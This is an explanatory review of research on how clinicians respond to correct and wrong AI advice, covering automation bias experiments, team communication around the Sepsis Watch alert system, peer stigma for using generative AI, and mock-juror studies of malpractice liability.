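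Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 of their physicians looked. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, with averages of 960 and 700 fixations. They didn't look significantly more at the system's explanations, or go back more often to the patient, the chart or the monitor. They may have had no need to look again, since they had already examined the patient and most of them went on to reject the unsafe dose, so this doesn't necessarily show that the advice stopped them from looking for more evidence.

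Clinicians who read images also make omission errors. Sánchez reports that their accuracy fell sharply in cases where the AI had missed a cancer.

### The work of checking

Some wrong advice takes more work to detect. In the chest X-ray experiment, bad advice was especially damaging in two cases where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas where readers are known to miss things. In another difficult case, participants could have found the correct diagnosis by adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image, but they could accept the proposed diagnosis without doing either.

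Checking the AI's answer takes knowledge as well as effort, and an instruction to check it assumes that the clinician has that knowledge. A physician who doesn't know that disease can be hidden behind the heart may not look there, however hard she tries. Sánchez points out that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

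Software makers often supply explanations to make a model's advice easier to check. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time on their own. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heat map showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

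The researchers had also trained models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps didn't protect the clinicians, even when they highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density. Jabbour says this is because a clinician has to understand both the model's explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Clinicians would see a heat map over the bones as a warning only if they realised that low bone density is a sign of age, not pneumonia.

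Because this study measured unaided accuracy, its 11.3-point loss is a better estimate of the harm done by wrong advice than the gap in the mammography study. If the same effects held on a real ward without heat maps, the gains and losses in accuracy would cancel out when about one case in five came with biased advice (2.9 / 14.2, or 20 per cent).

If effort matters, people should accept more wrong advice when they are short of time. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants read 21 short written cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. In half of the experiment, participants had 45 seconds per case, and they accepted 50.5 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Those with no time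 limit accepted 49.5 per cent. But the two groups also read different cases, so the near-identical figures don't show that time is unimportant.

### Credit for having been right before

In both groups of that experiment, the AI's first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, so they had seen it make no mistakes before the fifth. In one group, 16 of 34 people accepted the fifth recommendation, and in the other, 12 of 34 did.

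There is some evidence that the four good recommendations made participants more likely to accept the fifth, which was wrong. Participants who had trusted the previous recommendation more also tended to trust the current one more, by about a quarter of a point for each extra point on a seven-point scale. Choudhury and colleagues warn that this may only reflect a stable habit of giving high or low ratings. The order of right and wrong advice was also fixed, so the study can't show how many people would have accepted the fifth recommendation if it had come first. Festor and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because they made the first recommendation safe for every physician to establish some trust in the system. A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to see good or bad advice first and then give everyone the same wrong recommendation.

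Clinicians can also lose trust in an algorithm as they use it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 94 radiographers and radiography students X-rays of arms and hands with advice from an AI system that had done well in the laboratory but was right in only 12 of the 21 examinations used. Each participant saw three examinations. Their trust in the AI fell during the study. Its feedback still improved their accuracy, except when it was wrong and when students read X-rays that showed disease or injury.

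Relying more on a system with a good record is sensible, as the calculations about disagreement showed, but trust may also make clinicians more likely to accept its wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern among 223 dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more corrected more of their errors by following its advice, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers.

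### Clinicians who keep their own answers

Most of the dermatologists in that study hardly gave way to the AI's advice. Each of them rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the system was 80 per cent accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures. Across all 5,352 judgements, accuracy rose from 63.9 per cent before the advice to 64.9 per cent after it. The dermatologists would have reached 79 per cent by copying the system every time.

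When the dermatologists were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, so judgement retained was 86 per cent. When they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to a correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. Their main problem was under-reliance, since they left 1,245 errors uncorrected despite good advice and gave up 82 correct answers because of bad advice.

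Küper and colleagues counted ratings between 41 and 60 as wrong, so some of the uncorrected errors were expressions of doubt. A dermatologist who moved her rating of a benign lesion from 10 to 35 because of wrong advice still counted as having kept her answer, so the study may miss a good deal of anchoring. The dermatologists also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have helped them keep their original answer.

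In the same data, comparing only the final accuracy after right and wrong advice can be misleading. The dermatologists finished with 70 per cent accuracy when the advice was right and 44 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of more than 26 points. But the pictures that came with wrong advice happened to be harder, and the dermatologists had been right on only 51 per cent of them before seeing the advice, so the wrong advice itself lowered their accuracy by 7 points.

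*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study of ear images, found nearly the opposite. Clinicians first disagreed with the software in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these. Across all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors after seeing the advice and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Only 13 of those 46 had conflicted with the software's diagnosis, but there were few cases in which a clinician was right and the software disagreed. The published counts imply that clinicians kept their diagnosis in between 59 and 72 per cent of those cases.

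The table compares these two studies with the intensive care simulation and the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues. Only the first two rows show whether clinicians kept their own judgement, because the other two studies did not start with an agreed correct answer from the clinician.

| Study | Response to correct or safe advice | Response to wrong or unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists | corrected 10% of their errors | kept 86% of their correct answers |
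| Middle-ear images, professors and residents | adopted it in at least 84% of the cases they had wrong | kept 59–72% of their correct answers |
| Festor and colleagues, 38 intensive care physicians | would stop 29% of recommendations | would stop 83% of recommendations |
| Choudhury and colleagues, 59 nurses and 9 physicians | accepted 84% of recommendations | accepted 50% of recommendations |

The intensive care physicians did well at catching unsafe advice. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 92 per cent, but this includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion and didn't stop the recommendation. The conditions also favoured them, because the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told them that the system had never been tested on patients in advance of treatment. Even so, they would have let about 13 unsafe recommendations through, and their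 caution would have led them to stop about 44 safe ones.

Unsafe recommendations also made these physicians more likely to want a second opinion from another person. They wanted one in 40 per cent of trials before seeing any recommendation and in 57 per cent after seeing an unsafe one. After a safe recommendation the figure was 36 per cent, not significantly different from the initial 40 per cent.

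The nurses and physicians in the last row had much more trouble. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they had rated their trust in them about 0.8 points lower on the seven-point scale before learning which recommendations were correct. They still accepted or rejected correctly in 66 per cent of cases, compared with the 48 per cent they would have got right by accepting everything. Choudhury and colleagues didn't ask participants for their own diagnosis, so the wrong acceptances may include many cases in which the participant had no firm opinion to give up. The participants came from an online panel, and nobody verified their credentials.

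Several differences could explain why the dermatologists resisted while the ear clinicians switched. When only the clinician or the software was right, the software was right in about nine out of ten cases in the ear study and about seven out of ten in the dermatology study, so the ear clinicians had better reason to give way. Experience also matters. Professors of ear medicine accepted the software's diagnosis in 66 per cent of disagreements, compared with 84 per cent for senior residents and 80 per cent for junior ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, likewise reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. But they may also reject more good advice, as the experienced dermatologists did.

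### Automation bias, or just bad information?

Even physicians trained to question AI do worse when its advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group they were scoring.

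The physicians with access to error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

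Qazi and colleagues call this automation bias, and they have since tested nudges meant to reduce it. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who gets a wrong answer from a respected consultant about a difficult case will also do worse, on average, than one who gets a right answer, but nobody would call that a bias towards consultants.

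The objection is correct about what the trial can prove. All the physicians could get advice from the same AI system, and only the quality of the advice differed, so the result can't show that they would have resisted the same errors from a human. The trial also had no group without advice, so some of the 14 points may come from the second group missing out on good advice rather than being harmed by the errors.

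To settle the matter, researchers would need to give physicians identical wrong recommendations, label them at random as an AI system's or a senior colleague's, and include a third group that gets no advice. If the AI label led to more errors than the human label, the machine's authority would be causing some of the errors. If both labels increased errors equally compared with no advice, Zwaan and her co-authors would be right that the source doesn't matter. Researchers would also have to record what the physicians looked up or re-examined, because automation bias concerns how people search for information, and a wrong final answer doesn't show how they searched.

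Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Human experts had prepared all of it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels, and the label made no statistically significant difference for radiologists or for the other physicians. For the other physicians the result was close to significance (P = 0.08), so the study doesn't rule out a modest effect of the label. The radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but they still followed it.

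Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their drug experiment on members of the public without attributing the labels to an AI system, and those participants were misled in much the same way as the physicians. So neither AI nor medical training seems necessary to explain the effect, although the two studies involved different people, and comparing them can't show how much the AI attribution itself mattered.

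But Festor and colleagues cite earlier research, including their own prescribing experiment, in which AI advice influenced final decisions more than human advice did. Attitudes may also have shifted since the first X-ray study. In a later one, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians rated advice more highly when it was labelled as AI, and they were most accurate when the AI-labelled advice came with marks on the image. Because all the advice was correct, the study can't show whether the label makes errors harder to reject. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians preferred advice they believed an expert had written, although they could guess its true author only about as well as chance. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so clinicians may have attributed the advice they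 liked to experts.

Present evidence favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's position on the label, since the best direct test found that physicians follow wrong advice from a human about as readily as wrong advice from a machine. But an experiment that changes only the label leaves out most of the differences between software and a consultant in practice. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after reviewing a case themselves, and can then discuss it together. Software may offer its answer on every case, before the physician has looked. A consultant with a mistaken idea about pneumonia in the over-80s also misleads only the colleagues who ask her, whereas a biased model can repeat the mistake in every hospital that has installed it.

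## How algorithmic advice changes what clinical teams say to each other

Most of the experiments on deference tested clinicians one at a time, so they couldn't show whether a colleague would have talked a clinician out of a mistake. In a hospital, several people usually look after the same patient. A nurse may have noticed something the physician hasn't, and a junior doctor may have read an old letter nobody else remembers. That knowledge helps the patient only if they share it and their colleagues listen.

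Algorithmic advice could reduce discussion within clinical teams in four ways. A question may seem settled before anyone raises it. Nurses and junior doctors may hesitate to contradict a score, as they would a senior colleague's opinion. Clinicians may ask the software instead of a colleague. They may also hide their use of AI for fear of looking less competent, so colleagues cannot question the advice they followed.

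Researchers have seldom recorded what clinicians say to each other about algorithmic advice. Of the main studies, only one, a simulation with 45 intensive care teams, counted remarks. An anthropologist watched clinicians at work for more than thirty hours at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, but the published results are descriptive and include no counts. Other studies asked clinicians to recall their conversations, or measured ratings and decisions, from which we can only infer what people would say. Some of the best-known cases come from one nurse's account to a journalist.

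### Telephone calls about a risk score

The Duke observations concern Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates an emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe building and introducing it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. The hospital's earlier warning system had shown staff pop-up messages, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of them. The Sepsis Watch team wanted fewer alarms, so it sent the warnings to a nurse instead.

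This nurse belongs to a specialised rapid response team and monitors all the emergency patients remotely on a tablet. If a patient meets the criteria for sepsis, or the model puts the risk above 60 per cent, she phones the emergency physician in charge. The physician decides whether to treat for sepsis, a diagnosis the nurse may not make herself. In the original procedure, she could move the patient to another list only after speaking with the physician. The nurses and emergency physicians had no working relationship before Sepsis Watch, so many of these conversations would probably not have happened without it.

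Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians about the calls. One nurse said she gives her name, reports that the patient has come up as high risk, and mentions his cough and the tests and antibiotics the physician has already ordered. Then she asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The nurses worked out this approach themselves. They read the patient's record before phoning, saved up several patients for one call and avoided calling just before a shift change.

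Physicians sometimes asked nurses to explain the model's scores, which come without explanations. Dina Sarro, a nurse at Duke, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she "wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". A nurse who has read the patient's record can point to evidence such as falling blood pressure, so the physician doesn't have to accept or reject the score based only on a red card on a screen.

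Physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person on the phone. Even when they distrusted a particular warning, some watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Physicians also complained that the calls interrupted them and often told them nothing new. One noticed that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a test for infection, a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour later. He thought the model gave too much weight to the order. If he was right, such a call mostly reflected his own suspicion, and a physician who took it for independent confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice.

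*Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's 2020 study of the same project, describes the nurses' work as repair. The new system had disrupted relations between nurses and physicians, and the nurses mended them by choosing their words carefully and managing physicians' annoyance. Royer's (2020) summary of the study reports that hospital managers thought care had improved dramatically. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the warnings had caused the improvement, because regular calls about sepsis would have kept it on physicians' minds anyway. A trial could test this by having nurses make the same number of calls in two groups, prompted by the model in one and by a simple checklist in the other.

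All three studies describe one project at one hospital. Elish also co-wrote the paper by Sendak and colleagues, and four of the fifteen clinicians whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped design Sepsis Watch. The studies are good evidence that an algorithm can lead to conversations between people who didn't previously talk, but they can't show how often those conversations changed a decision for the better.

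### When the question seems settled

Conversations that didn't take place are much harder to observe. One physician in the interviews remembered at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. We don't know whether the lack of a call reassured anyone, or whether staff would have discussed those patients earlier without the system. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar patients on wards with and without the software and record whether anyone raised the possibility of sepsis.

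Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, and that they adjusted over time. The adjustment is encouraging, but the researchers don't report how many decisions the early trust affected or what led staff to adjust. Monthly meetings where clinicians and managers reviewed individual cases, including missed ones, may have helped.

After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring nurses to phone the physician if the physician had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Once treatment has begun, there may be little left to discuss. But a call is most likely to correct a mistake when the physician has ruled out sepsis despite a high score, because the physician and the model disagree.

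The change may still have been sensible, because only about one in five patients rated high-risk at Duke's threshold had or developed sepsis. The share was probably even lower among patients a physician had already examined and cleared.

There is also a theoretical reason to think software could narrow a discussion. Research on groups has found that members spend more time on information they all have than on facts only one of them knows, and that hearing others confirm the shared information strengthens the habit. A score on everyone's screen is shared information, so the team may discuss it and never get to one nurse's impression that the patient is more confused than yesterday.

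*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same research. Software is likely to hold information that nobody on the team has, and social pressure doesn't affect its output, so consulting it might bring something new into the discussion. Whether it adds to or reduces discussion overall probably depends on how the output reaches the team. Someone who looks up a trend that the others haven't seen has something to contribute, but team members may have less to say if they all read the same score before the meeting.

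Discussion does not reliably protect a group from bad advice. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI model. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. The participants weren't clinicians. Because the finding about reliance comes from their decisions, it doesn't show whether groups stopped discussing a case once they saw the model's answer or accepted the answer after a real argument.

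Professionals in the same hospital can treat algorithmic advice very differently. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three radiology departments of a large US hospital that used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. Radiologists in only one department consistently built the AI's results into their final judgements, which they did by questioning the results and relating them to their own reasoning. Those in the other two left the results out. AI advice therefore doesn't necessarily settle a question or raise a new one, because radiologists can ignore it. The study is mainly about how radiologists reach a judgement, and less about what they tell each other.

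### The score as a senior voice

Hospitals had trouble getting staff to speak up long before they had AI. Safety researchers use the term authority gradient for the difference in standing that makes a junior team member reluctant to contradict a senior one. People fear embarrassment or conflict, and they may doubt their own knowledge. If staff believe that an algorithm outperforms the doctors, questioning its score may feel to a nurse like contradicting someone more senior than the physician.

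Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in 2026, describes such a case. Adam Hart, an experienced nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the computer flagged sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to go ahead, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

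The hospital would not comment on the case, so this is only Hart's account. By his account, a nurse spoke up despite an alert, but much depended on chance, since the physician happened to be within earshot. We can't tell how much of the pressure on Hart came from the algorithm, because he was also contradicting a colleague in charge and a written protocol. He might have met the same resistance if a human triage nurse had suspected sepsis.

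In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported on nurses who disagreed with algorithmic alerts. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, one of them was Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged sepsis in one of her patients, but she was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception. A nurse in this position can follow the alert without discussing it with anyone, but she has to persuade a physician before she can act on her own judgement, so disagreeing takes more work even if she has no special respect for the algorithm.

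Beebe also told Scientific American about a wearable sensor that her hospital tested on her unit for about a year. Beebe, a union representative, asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly nurses should respond to its alerts. She felt that managers saw such questions as resistance to technology. The hospital decided against the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Her questions were about buying and using a device, not about a particular patient, but a nurse who feels that management has dismissed such questions may be slower to question an alert later.

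At Duke, the nurses deferred to physicians even when a computer's warning supported them. One told Sandhu and colleagues, "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician." She pointed out that the physician knew the patient, while she was only looking at a screen. Another nurse thought a physician who didn't know her would not take it well if she told them to start antibiotics. The score gave these nurses a reason to call the physician but no authority to insist. If a physician dismissed a correct warning, a nurse's deference would have left the mistake uncorrected, and the team would have relied too little on the algorithm.

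Whether a score ends discussion or starts it therefore seems to depend heavily on who passes it on. In Nevada, a charge nurse gave it to someone she was supervising, as part of an order. In North Carolina, a nurse raised it with an attending physician, as a question. The two hospitals had different rules and software, so comparing them can't prove this. Researchers could test it by giving simulated teams identical wrong scores, having a senior member announce them in some teams and a junior member in others, and counting how often anybody objected.

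Nogueira and Gleason go further in their opinion piece, *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, and argue that AI is eroding nurses' confidence. The nurses in these field reports seem to have trusted their own judgement. Hart and Beebe were both sure that the alert was wrong, and they needed someone with the authority to agree. But their cases reached the press because they objected, so nurses who did lose confidence would be missing from such reports.

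### Counting doubts in simulated intensive care

Bienefeld and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of software on what a team says. They filmed 45 four-person teams of intensive care physicians and nurses in Switzerland as each diagnosed and treated a mannequin with a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock or a collapsed lung. The AI agent was a ventilator that automatically adapts its settings to the patient, and every participant had worked with it for at least six months. An observer who didn't know the hypotheses coded 9,850 events, including every time someone searched the ventilator's data, asked a teammate for information, proposed a diagnosis or voiced a doubt about what a colleague was saying or doing.

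Two intensive care specialists then scored each team's treatment of the patient, and the researchers divided the teams at the median score. The table gives the average number of times each behaviour occurred in 20 minutes.

| Behaviour | Lower-performing teams | Higher-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing a doubt | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Proposing a diagnosis | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Searching the ventilator's data | 19.1 | 16.5 |
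| Asking a teammate for information | 17.9 | 22.3 |

Better teams did not voice significantly more doubts, and no other difference in the table was significant. But with only 45 teams, the difference in doubts would have been significant only if better teams had voiced about two more every 20 minutes. The study is too small to show that the amount of doubt makes no difference.

The timing of the doubts did differ. The researchers compared how often one behaviour directly followed another with what chance would predict, and counted z-scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant. In the higher-performing teams, doubts came straight after someone consulted the ventilator more often than chance (z = 5.09), but the lower-performing teams showed no clear pattern (z = 0.87). New diagnoses followed the same trend, with z-scores of 3.01 and 1.55 respectively.

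Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when it rests on information from a machine, because they are less exposed if the doubt turns out to be wrong. One of their examples shows how this might work. A team member rejects a colleague's suggestion that fluid is compressing the patient's heart. He points out that the breaths on the ventilator's display are far too small and adds that he can't hear clear breathing on the right side. His colleagues can check the first point by looking at the display.

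But the ventilator supplied measurements, which people can use to argue for or against an idea, rather than a diagnosis that a junior doctor would have to contradict. So the study gives some reason to think that software can support disagreement between colleagues, but we can learn little from it about whether people will disagree with the software. The researchers also didn't assign teams at random to consult the ventilator more or less, so skilled clinicians may have noticed more in its data, voiced better doubts and treated the patient better without the ventilator making anyone more willing to speak up.

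After someone asked a teammate for information, doubts were less common than chance would predict. The z-scores were −2.06 in the better teams and −1.92, just short of significance, in the others. Bienefeld and colleagues think the requests suppressed doubts. A simpler possible explanation is that one question to a colleague tends to lead to another, so a doubt may come two or three events later. The analysis looked only at the next coded event and would not have counted it.

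The setting also made it easier to speak. The teams were on a training day, and the instructors had tried to create an atmosphere where nobody feared embarrassment. A junior nurse on a night shift may find it harder to contradict a consultant, even with a display to point to.

### Asking the system instead of a colleague

A physician with a question about a drug used to phone a pharmacist or ask a colleague in the corridor. Now she can type it into a chatbot, which saves everyone time if she needs a simple fact. But in a difficult case, she may lose the chance for a colleague to notice that she has asked the wrong question or to remember the patient from last year. The colleague would also have known about the case and might have asked about it the next day.

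The worry that algorithmic advice changes what clinical teams say to each other is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* reports that people who work in teams with AI fall back on brief exchanges about the task and share less of the detail that good human teams discuss. It does not report that doctors have stopped consulting each other, and it notes that research on communication in healthcare teams is scarce. Its main advice is to train clinicians to draw information out of AI systems.

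The Swiss simulation offers weak evidence for concern. Lower-performing teams consulted the ventilator slightly more often than the better teams and asked each other for information less often. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and even if they are real, teams may have turned to the equipment because they were already struggling. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, physicians more often wanted a colleague's opinion after an unsafe recommendation, although this was only a stated preference.

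Software may also help people find the right colleague. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* describes how teams rely on members' knowledge of who knows what, and how often they overlook expertise they already have. An AI system could track that expertise and direct a physician treating a rare reaction to a colleague who has seen it before. But an organisation would have to design the system for this purpose, because a chatbot that answers every question directly gives the physician no particular reason to look for a colleague.

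Software can also give specialists information to discuss. Scientific American reports on ChatEHR, a tool that lets clinicians at Stanford Medicine ask questions about a patient's medical record. One physician said it had found critical information buried in a cancer patient's record, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a definitive diagnosis. The specialists still had to decide what the finding meant. This is a single enthusiastic report, and we don't know whether someone would have found the information without the tool.

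Researchers could study the question fairly directly by counting calls to pharmacists and informal consultations before and after a hospital introduces a chatbot. They would also need to know which questions had moved to the chatbot and whether its answers were as good. If physicians stopped asking colleagues about standard doses but still discussed their hardest cases, the total would fall, but patients might lose nothing.

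### Keeping quiet about AI

Colleagues can question advice only if they know about it. A physician may prefer not to mention that she used a chatbot, and an experiment at Johns Hopkins suggests why. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians, most of them physicians, to read a short description of a doctor treating a patient with diabetes and then rate the doctor. The description, assigned at random, said that the doctor used no generative AI, used it to check a decision, or used it as the main tool for making the decision.

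| Average rating of the doctor | No AI | AI to check the decision | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The low ratings in the last column may be partly fair, because a decision made mostly by AI is weaker evidence of a doctor's own skill. The ratings in the middle column are more troubling. That doctor used AI only to verify her decision, which Yang and colleagues think may protect against being swayed by the AI's first answer, but her peers still rated her skill almost a full point lower. On average, the same participants considered generative AI useful for making clinical assessments accurate. They seem to have thought that it helps but that a good doctor shouldn't need it.

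Yang and colleagues link the result to earlier research in which people who ask for advice seem less competent, even when the advice improves their decisions. So the penalty may not be specific to AI. The experiment had no version in which the doctor checked her decision with a colleague or a textbook. If phoning a specialist brought the same penalty, the results would reflect a general tendency to think less of people who ask for help. If there were no penalty for the call, clinicians would have a reason to conceal their use of AI in particular.

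About 7 per cent of the roughly 4,000 clinicians invited through a mailing list completed the survey, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to take part. All the respondents worked in one health system and read about one kind of patient. The survey took place in August and September 2024, when fewer clinicians had experience with these tools, and Yang and colleagues expect attitudes to change.

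The experiment measured what clinicians think of a colleague they know uses AI. Because doctors depend on their reputation for referrals, it is reasonable to infer that low ratings lead them to hide their use, but the experiment did not measure this. A physician might equally decide to be open and explain how she checked the answer.

If clinicians hide their use of AI, discussion could suffer in two ways. A nurse who knows a treatment plan came from a chatbot can ask whether anyone entered the patient's kidney function. If she thinks the plan is the physician's own, she has to challenge the judgement of someone with more authority, which is harder. Concealment can also make two opinions look more independent than they are. When two physicians separately consult the same model and follow its answer, their agreement adds nothing to that answer, but a colleague who doesn't know they used the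 model will find it reassuring.

The stigma seems to conflict with the Swiss simulation's suggestion that a machine makes it easier for people to speak up, but both could be true. The ventilator was standard equipment that everyone on the team could see, and the Duke nurses phoned about Sepsis Watch because it was their job. The doctor in the Johns Hopkins survey used AI to help with her own decision, which may have looked like weakness. This difference might explain why people mention one kind of advice freely and might hide the other, but no one has tested it. A direct test would compare a hospital's chatbot logs with what its physicians write in their notes and tell their colleagues.

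## Liability, patients and hospital rules as reasons to agree

Jurors, patients and managers may think less of a physician who ignores AI, even though the Johns Hopkins survey suggests that clinicians think less of a colleague who relies on it. A physician can therefore have reasons to follow advice that she believes is wrong. This is closer to defensive medicine, in which a doctor chooses the option that will be easiest to justify if something goes wrong. It isn't automation bias, because she has weighed the advice and still prefers her own answer. If she keeps quiet, neither her colleagues nor the patient will know that she disagreed.

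Many clinicians expect to be blamed whatever they do. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, report on a British project in which clinicians used a mock AI tool in consultations with actors playing patients. One decision was whether to start a patient on insulin. Clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for harm that others contributed to through decisions the clinicians couldn't control. The foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in negligence claims, funded the project.

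Experiments with mock jurors suggest that how much blame a physician receives depends on whether they agreed with the software, which could give them a reason to agree with it.

### One prescription, four possible lawsuits

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks. The hospital's AI system recommends either that dose or a non-standard one of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepts or rejects the recommendation.

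A malpractice claim requires an injury, and in the experiment the patient always comes to harm. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings when the patient comes to harm.

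| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | for it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard | for it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | against it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | against it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

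In 2020, mock jurors scored physicians 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had recommended the other one, whether they gave the standard or the non-standard dose. Giving the standard dose raised the score by only 0.68 points. The jurors therefore gave more weight to the AI's advice than to standard care, although legal scholars had expected standard care to be the physician's main protection.

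A physician who departs from standard care against the AI's advice is in the worst position. She might have a good reason, such as an unusual patient, but her rating in 2020 was 1.9 points lower than if she had followed the advice. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, giving standard care instead didn't make her any safer.

Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the four ratings did come out in the same order. But the AI's support added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. The smaller effect is evidence against that prediction, though the two samples may differ in other respects.

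The participants never judged a physician who had rightly overruled the AI, because her patient would have had no injury to sue over. Real courts also see only the overrides that ended badly, and a physician gets no legal credit for the ones that saved a patient.

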